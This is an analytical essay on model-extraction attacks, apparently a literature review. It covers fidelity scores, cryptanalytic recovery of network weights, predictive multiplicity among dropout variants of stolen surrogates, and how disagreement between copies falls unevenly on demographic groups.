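If c is close to one and w is small, fidelity is close to a. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore call the target's accuracy a limiting factor for fidelity. This is only a tendency. One of their surrogates, a ResNet-34 that copied SimpleNet, had a fidelity of 91.95%, slightly above the target's accuracy of 91.76%. A more accurate target doesn't always raise fidelity either. SimpleNet surrogates had 91.41% fidelity to the ResNet-34 trained from random weights, but only 90.33% to the more accurate pretrained one.

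An attack with 97% fidelity may have copied its target's errors no better than an attack with 91% fidelity, if the first attack's target made fewer errors.

We can work out what happened to every error from the published scores. The target ResNet-34 that started from random weights was right on 9,361 of the 10,000 images and wrong on 639. Joint accuracy was 92.15%, so both models were right on 9,215 images. Fidelity was 93.50%, so they gave the same label on 9,350 images, and on 135 of those the shared label was wrong. The surrogate was right on 9,667 images in total, so it corrected 452 of the target's errors. On the remaining 52 errors, it gave a different wrong label. The surrogate also made 146 new errors on images that the target had labelled correctly.

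The next table gives the same calculation for all three targets.

| Per 10,000 test images | SimpleNet | ResNet-34, random start | ResNet-34, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's errors | 824 | 639 | 286 |
| … repeated by the surrogate | 359 | 135 | 147 |
| … corrected by the surrogate | 325 | 452 | 112 |
| … replaced by another wrong label | 140 | 52 | 27 |
| Surrogate's new errors | 474 | 146 | 177 |
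| Surrogate's accuracy | 90.27% | 96.67% | 96.49% |
| Fidelity | 90.61% | 93.50% | 96.84% |

The surrogate in the middle column was pretrained on ImageNet, while its target was not, which gave the surrogate an advantage unrelated to the theft. In the other two columns, target and surrogate started in the same way, and the surrogate made more new errors than it corrected. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that training each pair in the same way is also why these two surrogates repeated a larger share of their targets' errors.

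The source of the queries probably matters too. In these attacks, the attacker queried the target with images from the target's training data. Networks usually make fewer mistakes on their training images than on new ones, so the target's answers may have contained few errors to copy.

Not all the repeated errors are evidence of copying, since unrelated models also share errors on hard images. The study doesn't compare the 135 repeated errors with the number an independently trained network would share with the target, so we can't tell how many the surrogate learned from the target's answers.

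More queries did little to change this. For the middle target, fidelity rose from 78.74% with 1,000 queries to 93.50% with 45,000, but the number of repeated errors fell from 205 to 135. Repeated errors rose for the other two targets, from 232 to 359 and from 121 to 147. For all three, at least 96% of the gain in fidelity came from images that the target had labelled correctly, so rising fidelity mostly reflects the surrogate getting better at the task.

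### When the surrogate is better than the target

A thief may not mind that the surrogate disagrees with the target if the surrogate is more accurate, since a customer who wants images labelled correctly would rather buy it. In the middle column of the table, the two models disagree on 650 images, and on 452 of them the surrogate is right and the target is wrong. The surrogate makes 333 errors in total, about half as many as the target.

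So a theft can still have succeeded despite low fidelity, if the owner fears a competing product. Fidelity drops by the same amount whether the surrogate corrects one of the target's errors or makes a new one, so with a score of 93.50%, the surrogate's accuracy could have been anywhere from about 87% to nearly 100%.

The pretrained ResNet-34 target has the same architecture and ImageNet start as the surrogate in the middle column, so comparing them helps show how much of the surrogate's quality came from the target. The target, which its owner trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, reached 97.14% accuracy, against 96.67% for the surrogate. An attacker who had the true labels could therefore have built a slightly better model without stealing anything. The target's contribution was the labels, which are valuable to someone who would otherwise have to pay people to label their images.

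In their ImageNet experiment, Jagielski and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the surrogate was more accurate than a network trained on ImageNet's public labels. The top prediction of their best surrogate from 130,000 images was correct 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a network trained in the same way on public labels. Using the target's answers instead of the public labels raised accuracy by two percentage points, but the surrogate was still far below the target's 84.2%.

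### Fidelity on the attacker's own images

Attackers often lack the owner's test data, so they judge their surrogates on their own images. To check how misleading this can be, Oliynyk and colleagues compared surrogates' fidelity on 5,000 validation images kept by each attacker with their fidelity on the CIFAR-10 test set. Some attackers used CINIC-10, a public dataset with the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10 but harder images, and others used images generated by Stable Diffusion. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 surrogates after 45,000 queries.

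| Target | CINIC-10, attacker's images | CINIC-10, test set | Artificial, attacker's images | Artificial, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 76.02% | 87.83% | 90.80% | 78.78% |
| ResNet-34, random start | 77.88% | 89.64% | 92.94% | 77.28% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 83.48% | 91.76% | 97.50% | 74.00% |

Attackers using CINIC-10 underestimated their surrogates' agreement with the target by 8 to 12 points, while those using artificial images overestimated it by 12 to 23.5 points. The artificial images were so easy that the surrogate and target both labelled nearly all of them correctly, and therefore agreed.

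The attacker's validation fidelity, measured on the artificial images, also ranked the three surrogates in the wrong order. It was highest for the copy of the pretrained ResNet-34, which had the lowest fidelity on the test set. An attacker who used validation fidelity to choose which copy to deploy would have picked the least faithful one.

Each of these scores is correct for the images it covers. The lower score is the relevant one for a business that plans to use the surrogate on pictures resembling CINIC-10. But in a dispute about copying, each side has a reason to choose a reference set that favors it. An owner could raise the score by picking easy images, on which all good models agree, and a suspected thief could lower it by picking hard or unusual ones.

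### Recovering the weights of a network

Attacks that recover the target's weights from its numerical outputs avoid the randomness of training, so they can achieve much higher fidelity on small networks. Jagielski and colleagues tested such an attack on networks with one hidden layer that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For networks of up to 50,000 parameters, the copy gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test images. At 100,000 parameters, it differed on two. A version that combined weight recovery with training reached 99.31% fidelity on networks with 400,000 parameters, and every adversarial example made on the copy also fooled the target.

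A copy with 100% fidelity on a test set didn't necessarily compute the same function as its target. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* tested Jagielski and colleagues' earlier attack on a network with 25,120 parameters, about the size for which they had reported perfect agreement on test images. On a billion random inputs, the copy's raw output differed from the target's by as much as 9. The paper's newer attack reduced the largest error to about two billionths.

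The same paper's (ε, δ) definition of functional equivalence allows errors above ε on a share δ of inputs. A sample of a billion inputs supports a claim with δ equal to one in a billion. For δ = 0, the paper instead lines up the neurons of the two networks, compares their weights, and calculates the largest error the differences could cause. This gives a guarantee for every input in the chosen domain, but it requires the weights of both networks, so an owner who can only query a suspected copy can't perform this check.

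Since then, attacks have improved mostly by reaching deeper networks, which are much harder to recover than wide ones. Foerster and colleagues ran their attack for 36 hours on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each. It recovered six neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) then recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, although each layer had only eight neurons.

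| Study | Network | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | One hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | Output error below 0.00000004 on every input in the domain |
| *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | Three hidden layers, 1,110 parameters | Output error below 0.0000001 on every input in the domain |
| Foerster and colleagues | Two hidden layers, 16,721 parameters | Recovery in 98 minutes |
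| Liu and colleagues | Eight hidden layers of eight neurons | Relative error of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space |

In the last row, δ is 0.27, so the error bound leaves out more than a quarter of the input space. The two networks may still give the same labels there, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 attack by Canales-Martínez and colleagues on a larger network, with 1.2 million parameters. But that attack determined only the signs of the weights and assumed that the attacker already knew their sizes.

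All the attacks in the table apply to fully connected ReLU networks. Liu and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any input, and receives raw outputs computed with 64-bit precision. The ResNet-34 targets in the copying experiments have about 200 times as many parameters as the largest network in the table. For models of that size, trained surrogates are still the practical threat, and fidelity is still the usual way to judge them.

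Researchers are trying to relax these assumptions one at a time. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses attackers who don't know the architecture. *Normal Alignment* (2026) seeks functional equivalence when the target returns only labels, but it covers only the last step for each neuron and assumes an earlier step has found the neuron's weights up to a scale factor. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) points out that existing methods need very accurate intermediate results, which ordinary computer arithmetic may not provide. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) still describes the field as reconstructing fully connected ReLU networks.

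### Similar labels from different weights

Fidelity does not indicate how much of the network an attacker has recovered. Foerster and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons and reversed the sign of one neuron in the second layer. The altered network's agreement with the original fell to 94.5%. With five reversed signs, agreement was between 55% and 68%, and with 28 it was 26.8%. A network with one wrong sign among 1,024 hidden neurons can therefore match its target about as often as the trained surrogates do, even though the surrogates' weights need not resemble the target's at all.

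A high-fidelity copy can also have wrong weights. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, reconstructs networks by recovering some of the weights and then training the rest on the target's labels. The first stage used privileged information, including the target's gradients and hidden activations, so the results don't show what an ordinary attacker could achieve. On the two smallest artificial targets, agreement on 5,000 new inputs was between 98.90% and 99.92% over 40 runs. When the program could not use the target's weights to determine the signs, it got more of the signs wrong, but the final agreement was still high. On two CIFAR-10 targets, agreement was only 56.40% and 58.29%, even with the privileged information.

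Biswas and colleagues also explain why label agreement, even on every possible input, can't show that a surrogate behaves like its target. Suppose the target gives an image a score of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and the surrogate multiplies every score by ten, giving 20 and 10. Multiplying by ten never changes which score is highest, so the two models give every image the same label and have 100% fidelity on any reference set. But when softmax converts the scores to probabilities, the target is 73% confident in "cat" and the surrogate is more than 99.99% confident. A business that uses the probabilities, for example to send doubtful cases to a human, would get very different results from the two models.

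### Why tree studies also use random inputs

Attackers can sometimes recover a decision tree exactly, because it has a finite number of branches and each branch gives one answer for a whole region of inputs. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Khouna and colleagues that recovered decision trees and random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, from counterfactual explanations. The attack requires each explanation to be the nearest input in its neighbourhood that changes the decision. The copies were functionally equivalent to the targets, and in many settings the attack needed far fewer queries than an older method. For comparison, Oksuz and colleagues report that a surrogate trained on predictions and counterfactuals reached about 93% fidelity after 1,000 queries on Adult, a census dataset.

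Khouna and colleagues also measured fidelity on uniformly random inputs, which can reach branches that ordinary test data miss. Suppose a bank's tree rejects everyone who owes more than 500,000 dollars, and the surrogate lacks this branch and approves them. If none of the 10,000 past applicants in the reference set owes that much, and the two trees agree everywhere else, fidelity is 100%. If the evaluator instead draws debts uniformly between zero and a million dollars, about half of the random applicants owe more than 500,000 dollars, and fidelity drops to about 50%.

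Random inputs, by contrast, can miss errors that affect many real applicants. Suppose the surrogate instead gets the branch for debts between 9,000 and 9,100 dollars wrong. This is 0.01% of the range, so a sample of 10,000 random debts has about a 37% chance of missing it. But if 2% of real applicants owe an amount in that range, perhaps because of a popular loan product, the surrogate gives all of them the wrong decision. Ordinary applications would reveal this error quickly, though random inputs are better at finding the missing branch for very large debts.

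## The 2026 experiment on families of surrogates with similar fidelity

The copying experiments compared one surrogate at a time with its target. Baltz and colleagues instead made thousands of slightly altered versions of each surrogate and counted how many people or images received a conflicting label from at least one version. On chest X-rays, the versions agreed with the target about 96% of the time, yet up to 74% of the images received a conflicting label from some version. The arithmetic of disagreement rates already supports their conclusion that high fidelity alone does not make a surrogate practically interchangeable with its target. The 74% figure is weaker additional evidence than it may appear, because an image counts even if only one of 5,000 versions gives it a conflicting label.

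### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

The experiment builds on the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that one dataset can support many models that are about equally accurate but explain the data differently. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting testimony. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) recounts one of his experiments, in which he trained a neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

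Breiman worried about explanations. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, were more concerned with the people who receive the predictions. They speak of predictive multiplicity when models that perform almost equally well give the same person different labels. Their definition starts from a baseline model h₀, usually the most accurate one available. Write R(h) for a model's error rate and ε for a small margin. The Rashomon set is then

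S(h₀, ε) = { h : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε }

where h ranges over all models of one type, such as linear classifiers. If the baseline is wrong about 10% of people and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every linear classifier that is wrong about at most 11%.

Marx and colleagues give a small example with 100 people and two yes-or-no features. Each of the four possible combinations describes 25 people, and the correct label is positive for anyone with exactly one "yes". No linear classifier gets all four combinations right. The best ones get three right, and there are four of these, each wrong on a different combination. All four classifiers are 75% accurate, but any two disagree about 50 people, and nobody gets the same label from all four.

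They also looked at real data, including the COMPAS dataset on criminal reoffending. For linear classifiers, they could search the whole Rashomon set with exact optimisation instead of sampling from it. One classifier was only 1% less accurate than the best, yet its predictions differed for more than 17% of people. Across the whole set, 44% of people could get a different prediction depending on the model.

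### Ambiguity, discrepancy and Rashomon capacity

The 17% and the 44% are the two measures that Marx and colleagues introduced. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single model in the Rashomon set contradicts the baseline. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set contradicts the baseline. For N inputs,

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

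ambiguity = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The formulas differ only in where the maximum is taken. Discrepancy uses the single worst model for the whole dataset, while ambiguity can use a different model for each person.

Suppose a baseline decides on four loan applicants, and three variants each change the decision for a different person.

| Model | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Disagreement with baseline |
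|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | approve | approve | reject | reject | 0% |
| Variant A | **reject** | approve | reject | reject | 25% |
| Variant B | approve | **reject** | reject | reject | 25% |
| Variant C | approve | approve | **approve** | reject | 25% |

Discrepancy is 25%, because no variant changes more than one of the four decisions. Ambiguity is 75%, because three of the four people get a different decision from at least one variant. A lender who replaces the baseline with one of these variants changes only one decision.

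Both measures use only labels. Hsu and Calmon object that using only labels can exaggerate a conflict. If one model gives an applicant a 0.49 probability of repaying and another gives her 0.51, the models barely differ, but a cutoff of 0.5 makes one label a rejection and the other an approval. They therefore propose Rashomon capacity, which uses the probabilities.

Hsu and Calmon compute the capacity of one input from the probabilities that every model in the Rashomon set gives for it. They weight the models so that the weighted average distance of their predictions from a central prediction is as large as possible. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the largest average distance is C bits, the capacity is 2ᶜ. It ranges from one, when all models give the same probabilities, to the number of classes,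 when every class has at least one model that gives it a probability of one.

With two classes, models that give an applicant probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 have a capacity of about 1.0002, while models that give 0.1 and 0.9 have a capacity of about 1.44. Hsu and Calmon prove that for each input, some subset of models no larger than the number of classes has the same capacity as the entire set. Two models are therefore enough for an approve-or-reject decision. Capacity, like ambiguity, is a worst case for each person.

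### Sampling the set with dropout

Nobody can list all the neural networks in a Rashomon set, so researchers work with a sample. They can retrain the network many times from new random starting weights, but this is slow. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses dropout, which randomly removes some of a network's neurons. Engineers normally use dropout during training to keep the network from fitting its data too closely. Applied to a finished network, it produces a slightly different network each time. On six small datasets, this was 29 to 306 times faster than retraining.

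A dropout variant belongs to the Rashomon set only if it performs almost as well as the original, so researchers have to filter out the rest. Hsu, Li and colleagues measured the effect of skipping this filter on a credit approval dataset, with a dropout rate of 4%. At the 80th percentile of applicants, the variance of the models' scores was about 18 times as large without the filter as with it. On the six datasets, none of the ordinary dropout variants qualified at the tightest margin, and at most 75% did at looser ones.

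### Targets, attacks and variants

Baltz and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training the target, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing. They used two attacks. In Knockoff Nets, the attacker chooses queries adaptively, with a reward based on the surrogate's loss. They also balanced the pool of possible queries across the target's predicted classes. In the other attack, which they call prediction-API stealing, the attacker trains the surrogate on the target's probabilities.

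| Data | Tasks | Architecture of target and surrogate | Variants per dropout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census survey | Income above $50,000; employed or not; same address as a year ago | One hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units | 5,000 |
| Medical images | Breast ultrasound (two classes); optical coherence tomography, or OCT (four classes); chest X-rays (two classes) | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 5,000 |
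| Financial text | Sentiment (two classes) | BERT, a language model | 500 |

They trained one target for each dataset and ran each of the two attacks on it once. They then applied dropout to each surrogate at ten rates, from 1% to 10%, which gave 50,000 variants of each surrogate, or 5,000 for text.

The next table compares the published figures. For the census tasks, the fidelity figures cover all ten dropout rates, while the ambiguity and discrepancy figures cover only rates up to 3%.

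| Task | Fidelity | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Above 91% (Knockoff Nets); mostly above 85% (prediction API) | 20% to 74% | 8% to 10% |
| Employment | About 95% (Knockoff Nets); above 94% (prediction API) | 28% to 65% | 3.8% to 5% |
| Same address | Near 100% (Knockoff Nets); above 94% (prediction API) | 40% to 100% | Near 0% |
| Chest X-rays, all rates | About 96% | 30% to 74% | Below 4.4% |
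| OCT scans, prediction API, rates up to 3% | 91.6% to 92.7% | 73% to 79% | Plot only |
| Breast ultrasound | About 81% | Above 80% by a rate of 3% | Plot only |
| Financial text, all rates | 92.3% to 94.5% | 14% to 87% | Plot only |

The financial text shows the pattern most clearly. As the dropout rate rises from 1% to 10% under Knockoff Nets, fidelity falls only from 93.1% to 92.3%, while ambiguity rises from 14% to 87%. The breast ultrasound results are less relevant because a surrogate that disagrees with its target on 19% of images is not a high-fidelity copy.

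Baltz and colleagues take the high ambiguity as evidence that queries do not identify a unique copy of the target. On their reading, the prediction many people get may depend on which near-equivalent surrogate the attacker obtains.

### How ambiguity reaches 100%

Sampling more models can raise ambiguity but never lower it. Hsu and Calmon describe an extreme case in which a Rashomon set contains 1,000 models, each wrong about a different one of 1,000 inputs. Every model is 99.9% accurate, yet ambiguity can be 100%.

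If each variant contradicts the baseline about each person with the same small probability q, independently of everything else, then the expected ambiguity with M variants is 1 − (1 − q)ᴹ.

| Each variant's disagreement with the baseline | 100 variants | 500 variants | 5,000 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 100% |

Real disagreements are less evenly spread than this, because people close to the decision boundary change label much more often than others. This makes ambiguity lower for the same average disagreement. The table still gives a sense of scale. It also suggests that one shouldn't compare the ambiguity of the text surrogates, with 500 variants per rate, with that of the image surrogates, with 5,000.

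On the address task, for example, ambiguity runs from 40% to 100% at low dropout rates, while discrepancy stays near zero. Baltz and colleagues describe this as up to 100% of individuals receiving conflicting predictions. But in the simple calculation, 5,000 variants that each disagree with the baseline on one person in 10,000 produce 39% ambiguity, and raising the disagreement to one person in 1,000 produces 99%. An attacker who picked any one of those variants would have a model almost identical to the baseline on the test set.

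It is still surprising that every person changes label in some variant, including people about whom the surrogate should be fairly sure. The software might have drawn a new pattern of missing neurons for each person, instead of one pattern for the whole test set. Changes would then fall on people more or less independently, as in the calculation above, and a "variant" would not be one fixed model. The paper doesn't specify how the patterns were drawn.

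The near-perfect fidelity on this task may not mean much either. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the census tasks, reports that always guessing "same address" is right for 73.6% of people in its national sample from 2018. Logistic regression reaches 73.7%, and a stronger method based on decision trees reaches 75.7%. If the data in the 2026 experiment were similarly uninformative, the target may have predicted "same address" for nearly everyone. A surrogate that did the same would have near-perfect fidelity without having learned much from the target.

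The chest X-rays allow a more exact check because the paper gives figures for both measures. No variant contradicts the baseline on more than 4.35% of images. Seventeen variants that each contradict it on a different 4.35% would produce the highest ambiguity, 73.7%, and the experiment has 5,000 variants at each dropout rate. The average variant's disagreement with the baseline could therefore be anything from about 0.015% to 4.35%. Any two variants must agree on at least 91.3% of images.

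One of the measures that Hsu, Li and colleagues list would avoid this problem. It is the probability that two randomly chosen models from the Rashomon set disagree about a given person. Ambiguity counts an image fully whether one variant contradicts the other 4,999 or the variants split evenly. Two randomly chosen variants would disagree only 0.04% of the time in the first case and about half the time in the second.

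The income task gives better evidence of real differences, since discrepancy there is between 8% and 10% even at low dropout rates. At least one variant therefore disagrees with the baseline about nearly one person in ten, and this can't be explained by the way ambiguity takes a maximum across variants for each person. However, fidelity on this task was only a little above 91% under one attack and lower under the other, so the fidelity score already showed that the surrogates' labels differed from the target's for many people.

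### A perfect copy would have the same problem

If an attacker steals the target's weights and deploys an exact duplicate, we can apply dropout to the duplicate and get thousands of variants whose predictions differ from the duplicate's for various people. Ambiguity is just as high as it would be for dropout variants of the target itself, so the theft did not cause it.

The experiment would therefore need a comparison with dropout variants of the target, which the paper does not report. If those variants were much less ambiguous than the surrogate's, something about the extraction would have made the surrogate less stable. If they were equally ambiguous, the measure would reflect the task, the architecture and the dropout rate. Hsu, Li and colleagues found substantial ambiguity around models that nobody had stolen, so one should expect at least some around the targets.

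This matters because Baltz and colleagues attribute the variation to the extraction, which they call a source of multiplicity in its own right. Different surrogates can fit the same answers from the target, but dropout doesn't generate surrogates that fit those answers equally well. It randomly damages one finished surrogate, and nobody checks the result against the answers, except perhaps through a filter on overall performance.

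The paper also doesn't identify the baseline model h₀, which it calls only the "reference model." The surrogate seems the natural choice, since the variants surround it. If so, ambiguity and discrepancy measure how the variants differ from the surrogate, and the target doesn't enter the calculation.

However, the numbers would also be consistent with using the target as the baseline. On chest X-rays, fidelity of about 96% means about 4% disagreement with the target, and discrepancy is just below 4.35%. For employment, disagreement with the target is about 5% and discrepancy reaches 5%. If the target is the baseline, discrepancy is one minus the lowest fidelity among the variants, so it adds no new kind of information.

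### One surrogate and many variants

An attacker deploys one model, normally with dropout turned off, so a customer who submits the same application twice gets the same answer both times. One would compare that model directly with the target to find out whether it can replace the target in a given use. The behaviour of 5,000 damaged versions is relevant only if we can learn something from it about the surrogates real attackers might end up with.

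A network with a few missing neurons could resemble the surrogate that slightly different training would have produced. An attacker could also generate such variants deliberately and select one with a desired property, such as a smaller gap between groups. Baltz and colleagues don't test either possibility.

In the 2026 experiment, all variants under one attack share the same queries and the same training run, so we can't tell from their spread how much a second thief's surrogate would differ from the first's. A more direct test would be to repeat the theft many times, with new queries and a newly trained surrogate each time, and compare the results. The earlier Fashion-MNIST experiment by Jagielski and colleagues comes closer to this, since they ran each extraction ten times.

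For the same reason, the experiment offers little evidence about differences between attacks. Baltz and colleagues report that Knockoff Nets and prediction-API stealing can lead to different families of surrogates. But on chest X-rays, the highest ambiguity was 72.0% for one attack and 73.7% for the other. Each attack was run only once, so a difference this small could come from random choices in training.

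It is also unclear whether the variants belong to a Rashomon set. Only the description of the text experiment mentions a filter, and it doesn't state the margin. For the census tasks and medical images, the paper describes sampling 5,000 variants at each rate but no step that removes the bad ones. It reports the variants' fidelity but not their accuracies. Its definition of the set requires similar error rates but doesn't specify whether an error means a departure from the true label or from the target's answer.

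For the income task under prediction-API stealing, fidelity visibly declined as the dropout rate rose. Some variants were therefore worse copies than the surrogate they came from, so their conflicts with the baseline are not evidence that equally good copies conflict. The results at dropout rates of up to 3% are more convincing because fidelity was higher there.

### Differences between racial groups

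On the census tasks, Baltz and colleagues also compared predictions for White and Black people. They calculated the gaps in statistical parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalised odds. The predictive equality gap is the difference between the groups' false positive rates, and the equalised odds gap is the sum of that difference and the equal opportunity gap.

These results are the most relevant to whether a surrogate could replace its target, since a fidelity score alone can allow large changes in a small group. But the paper shows the gaps only in plots, without giving values in the text. According to its description of the results, the gaps varied little for the address task and more for income and employment, including shifts in statistical parity and equal opportunity under prediction-API stealing. The paper's later discussion instead names income and address as the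 tasks that varied most.

The earlier description is more plausible. Models that predict "same address" for nearly everybody do so in both groups, so the gaps can't vary much. The later mention of the address task may be a mistake for the employment task, but readers can't tell which description is right without the values.

The text doesn't report the targets' gaps, so even if its values for the variants are accurate, readers can't tell how far any surrogate departed from its target.

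Each box in the fairness plots also combines variants from all ten dropout rates, which makes it hard to separate differences among equally faithful surrogates from the effect of increasing dropout. For income under prediction-API stealing, fidelity changed over that range, so part of the spread in fairness may come from differences in fidelity. A better comparison would group variants into narrow ranges of fidelity, such as 94% to 95%, and report the gaps within each group.

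The tasks also differ from loan decisions. Predicting that someone still lives at the same address does not grant or refuse them anything, so a gap in those predictions isn't a disadvantage in itself. The census data are reasonable for testing the method, but the consequences for applicants depend on how an institution uses the predictions.

### Capacity values below one and the date of the census data

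Baltz and colleagues give Hsu and Calmon's formula for Rashomon capacity, 2ᶜ, which can never be less than one. But all the values they report are below one, from 0.08 for financial text to 0.69 for income.

The likely explanation is that the reported values are the exponent C, since Hsu, Li and colleagues, whose dropout method the experiment follows, define capacity as C without the power of two. If so, and if the unit is bits, the highest value for income corresponds to a capacity of about 1.61 on a scale from one to two. That is a large spread, somewhat larger than for two models that give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9.

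The meaning of the reported 0.6915 depends, however, on its unit, which the paper doesn't state. If the software used natural logarithms instead of base two, the largest possible exponent for two classes would be 0.693. The reported figure would then be almost the maximum, so for a typical person one variant would be nearly certain of a high income and another nearly certain of the opposite. The paper also doesn't explain how it combines the capacities of individual inputs into one figure, which could be an average or a high percentile.

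The exponent's maximum also depends on the number of classes. It is one bit for tasks with two classes and two bits for the OCT scans, which have four. The reported values of 0.37 to 0.48 for the OCT scans are therefore a smaller fraction of the maximum than the same values would be for chest X-rays.

The date of the census data is a simpler error. Baltz and colleagues write that the three datasets come from a 1994 US census survey, but Ding and colleagues, who created the tasks, used the American Community Survey from 2014 to 2018. The 1994 survey is the source of UCI Adult, the older dataset that Ding and colleagues wanted to replace. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) uses the same tasks and gives the 2018 survey as its source.

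The wrong date doesn't change any of the scores, but the experiment is harder to repeat because the paper gives neither the correct year nor the states the data came from. Leaving out the states matters most for the fairness results, since Ding and colleagues found that fairness measures on these tasks vary greatly from state to state.

### Whether the results understate the problem

Baltz and colleagues acknowledge that dropout explores only the neighbourhood of one surrogate. They argue that this makes their results conservative, because the full Rashomon set may contain models that differ even more. Hsu and Calmon similarly point out that a sample from a Rashomon set can miss conflicts that exist in the full set, but any conflict found in the sample also exists in the full set.

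This holds only if all the sampled models belong to the set. Without a filter, a sample can include models that perform too badly to qualify, which can make the measured ambiguity too high. The argument is strongest for the financial text, where the paper mentions a filter.

The full Rashomon set may also be the wrong standard. It includes every model of the chosen architecture that performs well enough, even models that no realistic training process would produce. An owner who wants to know what a thief has gained cares about the surrogates that attacks produce, which may vary far less.

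Hsu, Li and colleagues have some evidence on this, although their models learned from true labels and not from a target's answers. They compared dropout with retraining on small networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, like those in the census tasks. On two of the datasets, bank marketing and mammography, retrained networks had almost no ambiguity, while dropout variants with similar losses had a lot. If surrogates behave the same way, two thieves who attack a small census model might end up with surrogates that make nearly the same predictions, and dropout would greatly exaggerate how much those surrogates differ.

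For large image networks, they found instead that retraining produced more varied models than dropout did, because large networks have many different solutions and dropout stays close to one of them. The argument that the results are conservative is therefore more convincing for the medical images than for the census tasks.

The other reply concerns architecture. In every experiment, the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, which Baltz and colleagues describe as favourable to the attacker. They expect a mismatch to make surrogates more varied, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. A mismatch might also lower fidelity, in which case the problem would be visible in the usual score. To show that fidelity misses something, researchers would have to find surrogates with different architectures that agree with the target equally often, then measure whether they differ more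 in their effects on people.

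## Group-level studies: who receives the changed decisions

A copy's decisions often differ from the original's more for some groups of people than for others. The group with the most disagreement isn't always the smallest, and the gap in approval rates between groups can stay almost the same after copying.

Most of the evidence comes from copies made for purposes other than theft. Baltz and colleagues measured gaps between groups on stolen models in a 2026 experiment, but showed them only in plots. Better numerical data exist for surrogates trained to explain a complicated model, and for small models that companies train on the answers of large ones.

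### Surrogates that explain a model

To explain a complicated model, a company can train a simple one on its answers and let people read that instead. Model theft works in almost the same way, except that the copy doesn't have to be simple enough to read, so a thief can usually get a closer one.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured the fidelity of such surrogates by sex or race. The models predicted whether someone has a high income (the Adult census data), whether a law student will pass the bar exam, whether a patient will die in intensive care, and whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers used half of each dataset to train the target, 30% to train the surrogate, and the rest for tuning and testing. No model took sex or race as an input.

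The targets were logistic regressions and small neural networks. The two surrogates were a small decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), which fits a separate curve for each input feature and adds the results.

The largest differences were in the law school data, which has five racial groups. When the target was a neural network, the GAM's fidelity for the worst-served group was 13.5 percentage points below its average, and the tree's was 11.5 points below. In a closely related run, the GAM's overall fidelity was 92.7%, so a 13.5-point shortfall would put the worst-served group at about 79%.

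On the other three datasets, no group was more than 1.5 points below the average. The GAM's shortfall on the law school data also fell to only 0.9 points when the target was a logistic regression. A GAM can represent a logistic regression exactly, so part of the unevenness probably comes from using a surrogate that is too simple for its target. A thief who knows the target's architecture may therefore produce a more even copy.

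Balagopalan and colleagues found a larger gap for LIME, a method that fits a new linear model around each person. The gap between men and women on the Adult dataset was 20.6 points. But nobody could replace the target with thousands of one-person models, so this figure has little bearing on theft.

### Why disagreement gathers in some groups

Most disagreements between two similar models are about people close to the line between approval and rejection. Suppose a bank's target approves applicants who owe less than 9,000 dollars, and the surrogate approves those who owe less than 8,500. The models disagree only about people who owe between 8,500 and 9,000. If 2% of group A and 8% of group B are in that range, fidelity is 98% in group A and 92% in group B. If the groups are equal in size, overall fidelity is 95%.

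*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) explains why more accurate models can disagree about more people. A model that fits the data closely has a more complicated decision boundary, and small changes in training can shift that boundary in many places.

The surrogate also has less training data on small groups. If an attacker sends 10,000 applications and 1% come from a particular group, the surrogate learns about that group from only 100 answers. Getting 20 of them wrong lowers overall agreement by just 0.2 percentage points, so training hardly penalises those errors. Where there are few queries, the surrogate may extend the pattern it learned from everyone else.

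However, a target's decisions for a small group can also be easy to copy. Across the 16 combinations of dataset, target and surrogate (tree or GAM) that Balagopalan and colleagues tested, the majority group had the lowest fidelity in seven. On Adult, men had the lowest fidelity in three of the four combinations, probably because the target predicts a low income for a larger share of women than men. The neural network predicted a high income for about 20% of people, with a gap of 16 percentage points between the sexes. If a third of the people are women, it predicted a high income for about 25% of men and 9% of women. A surrogate that predicted a low income for everyone would then have about 91% fidelity for women and 75% for men.

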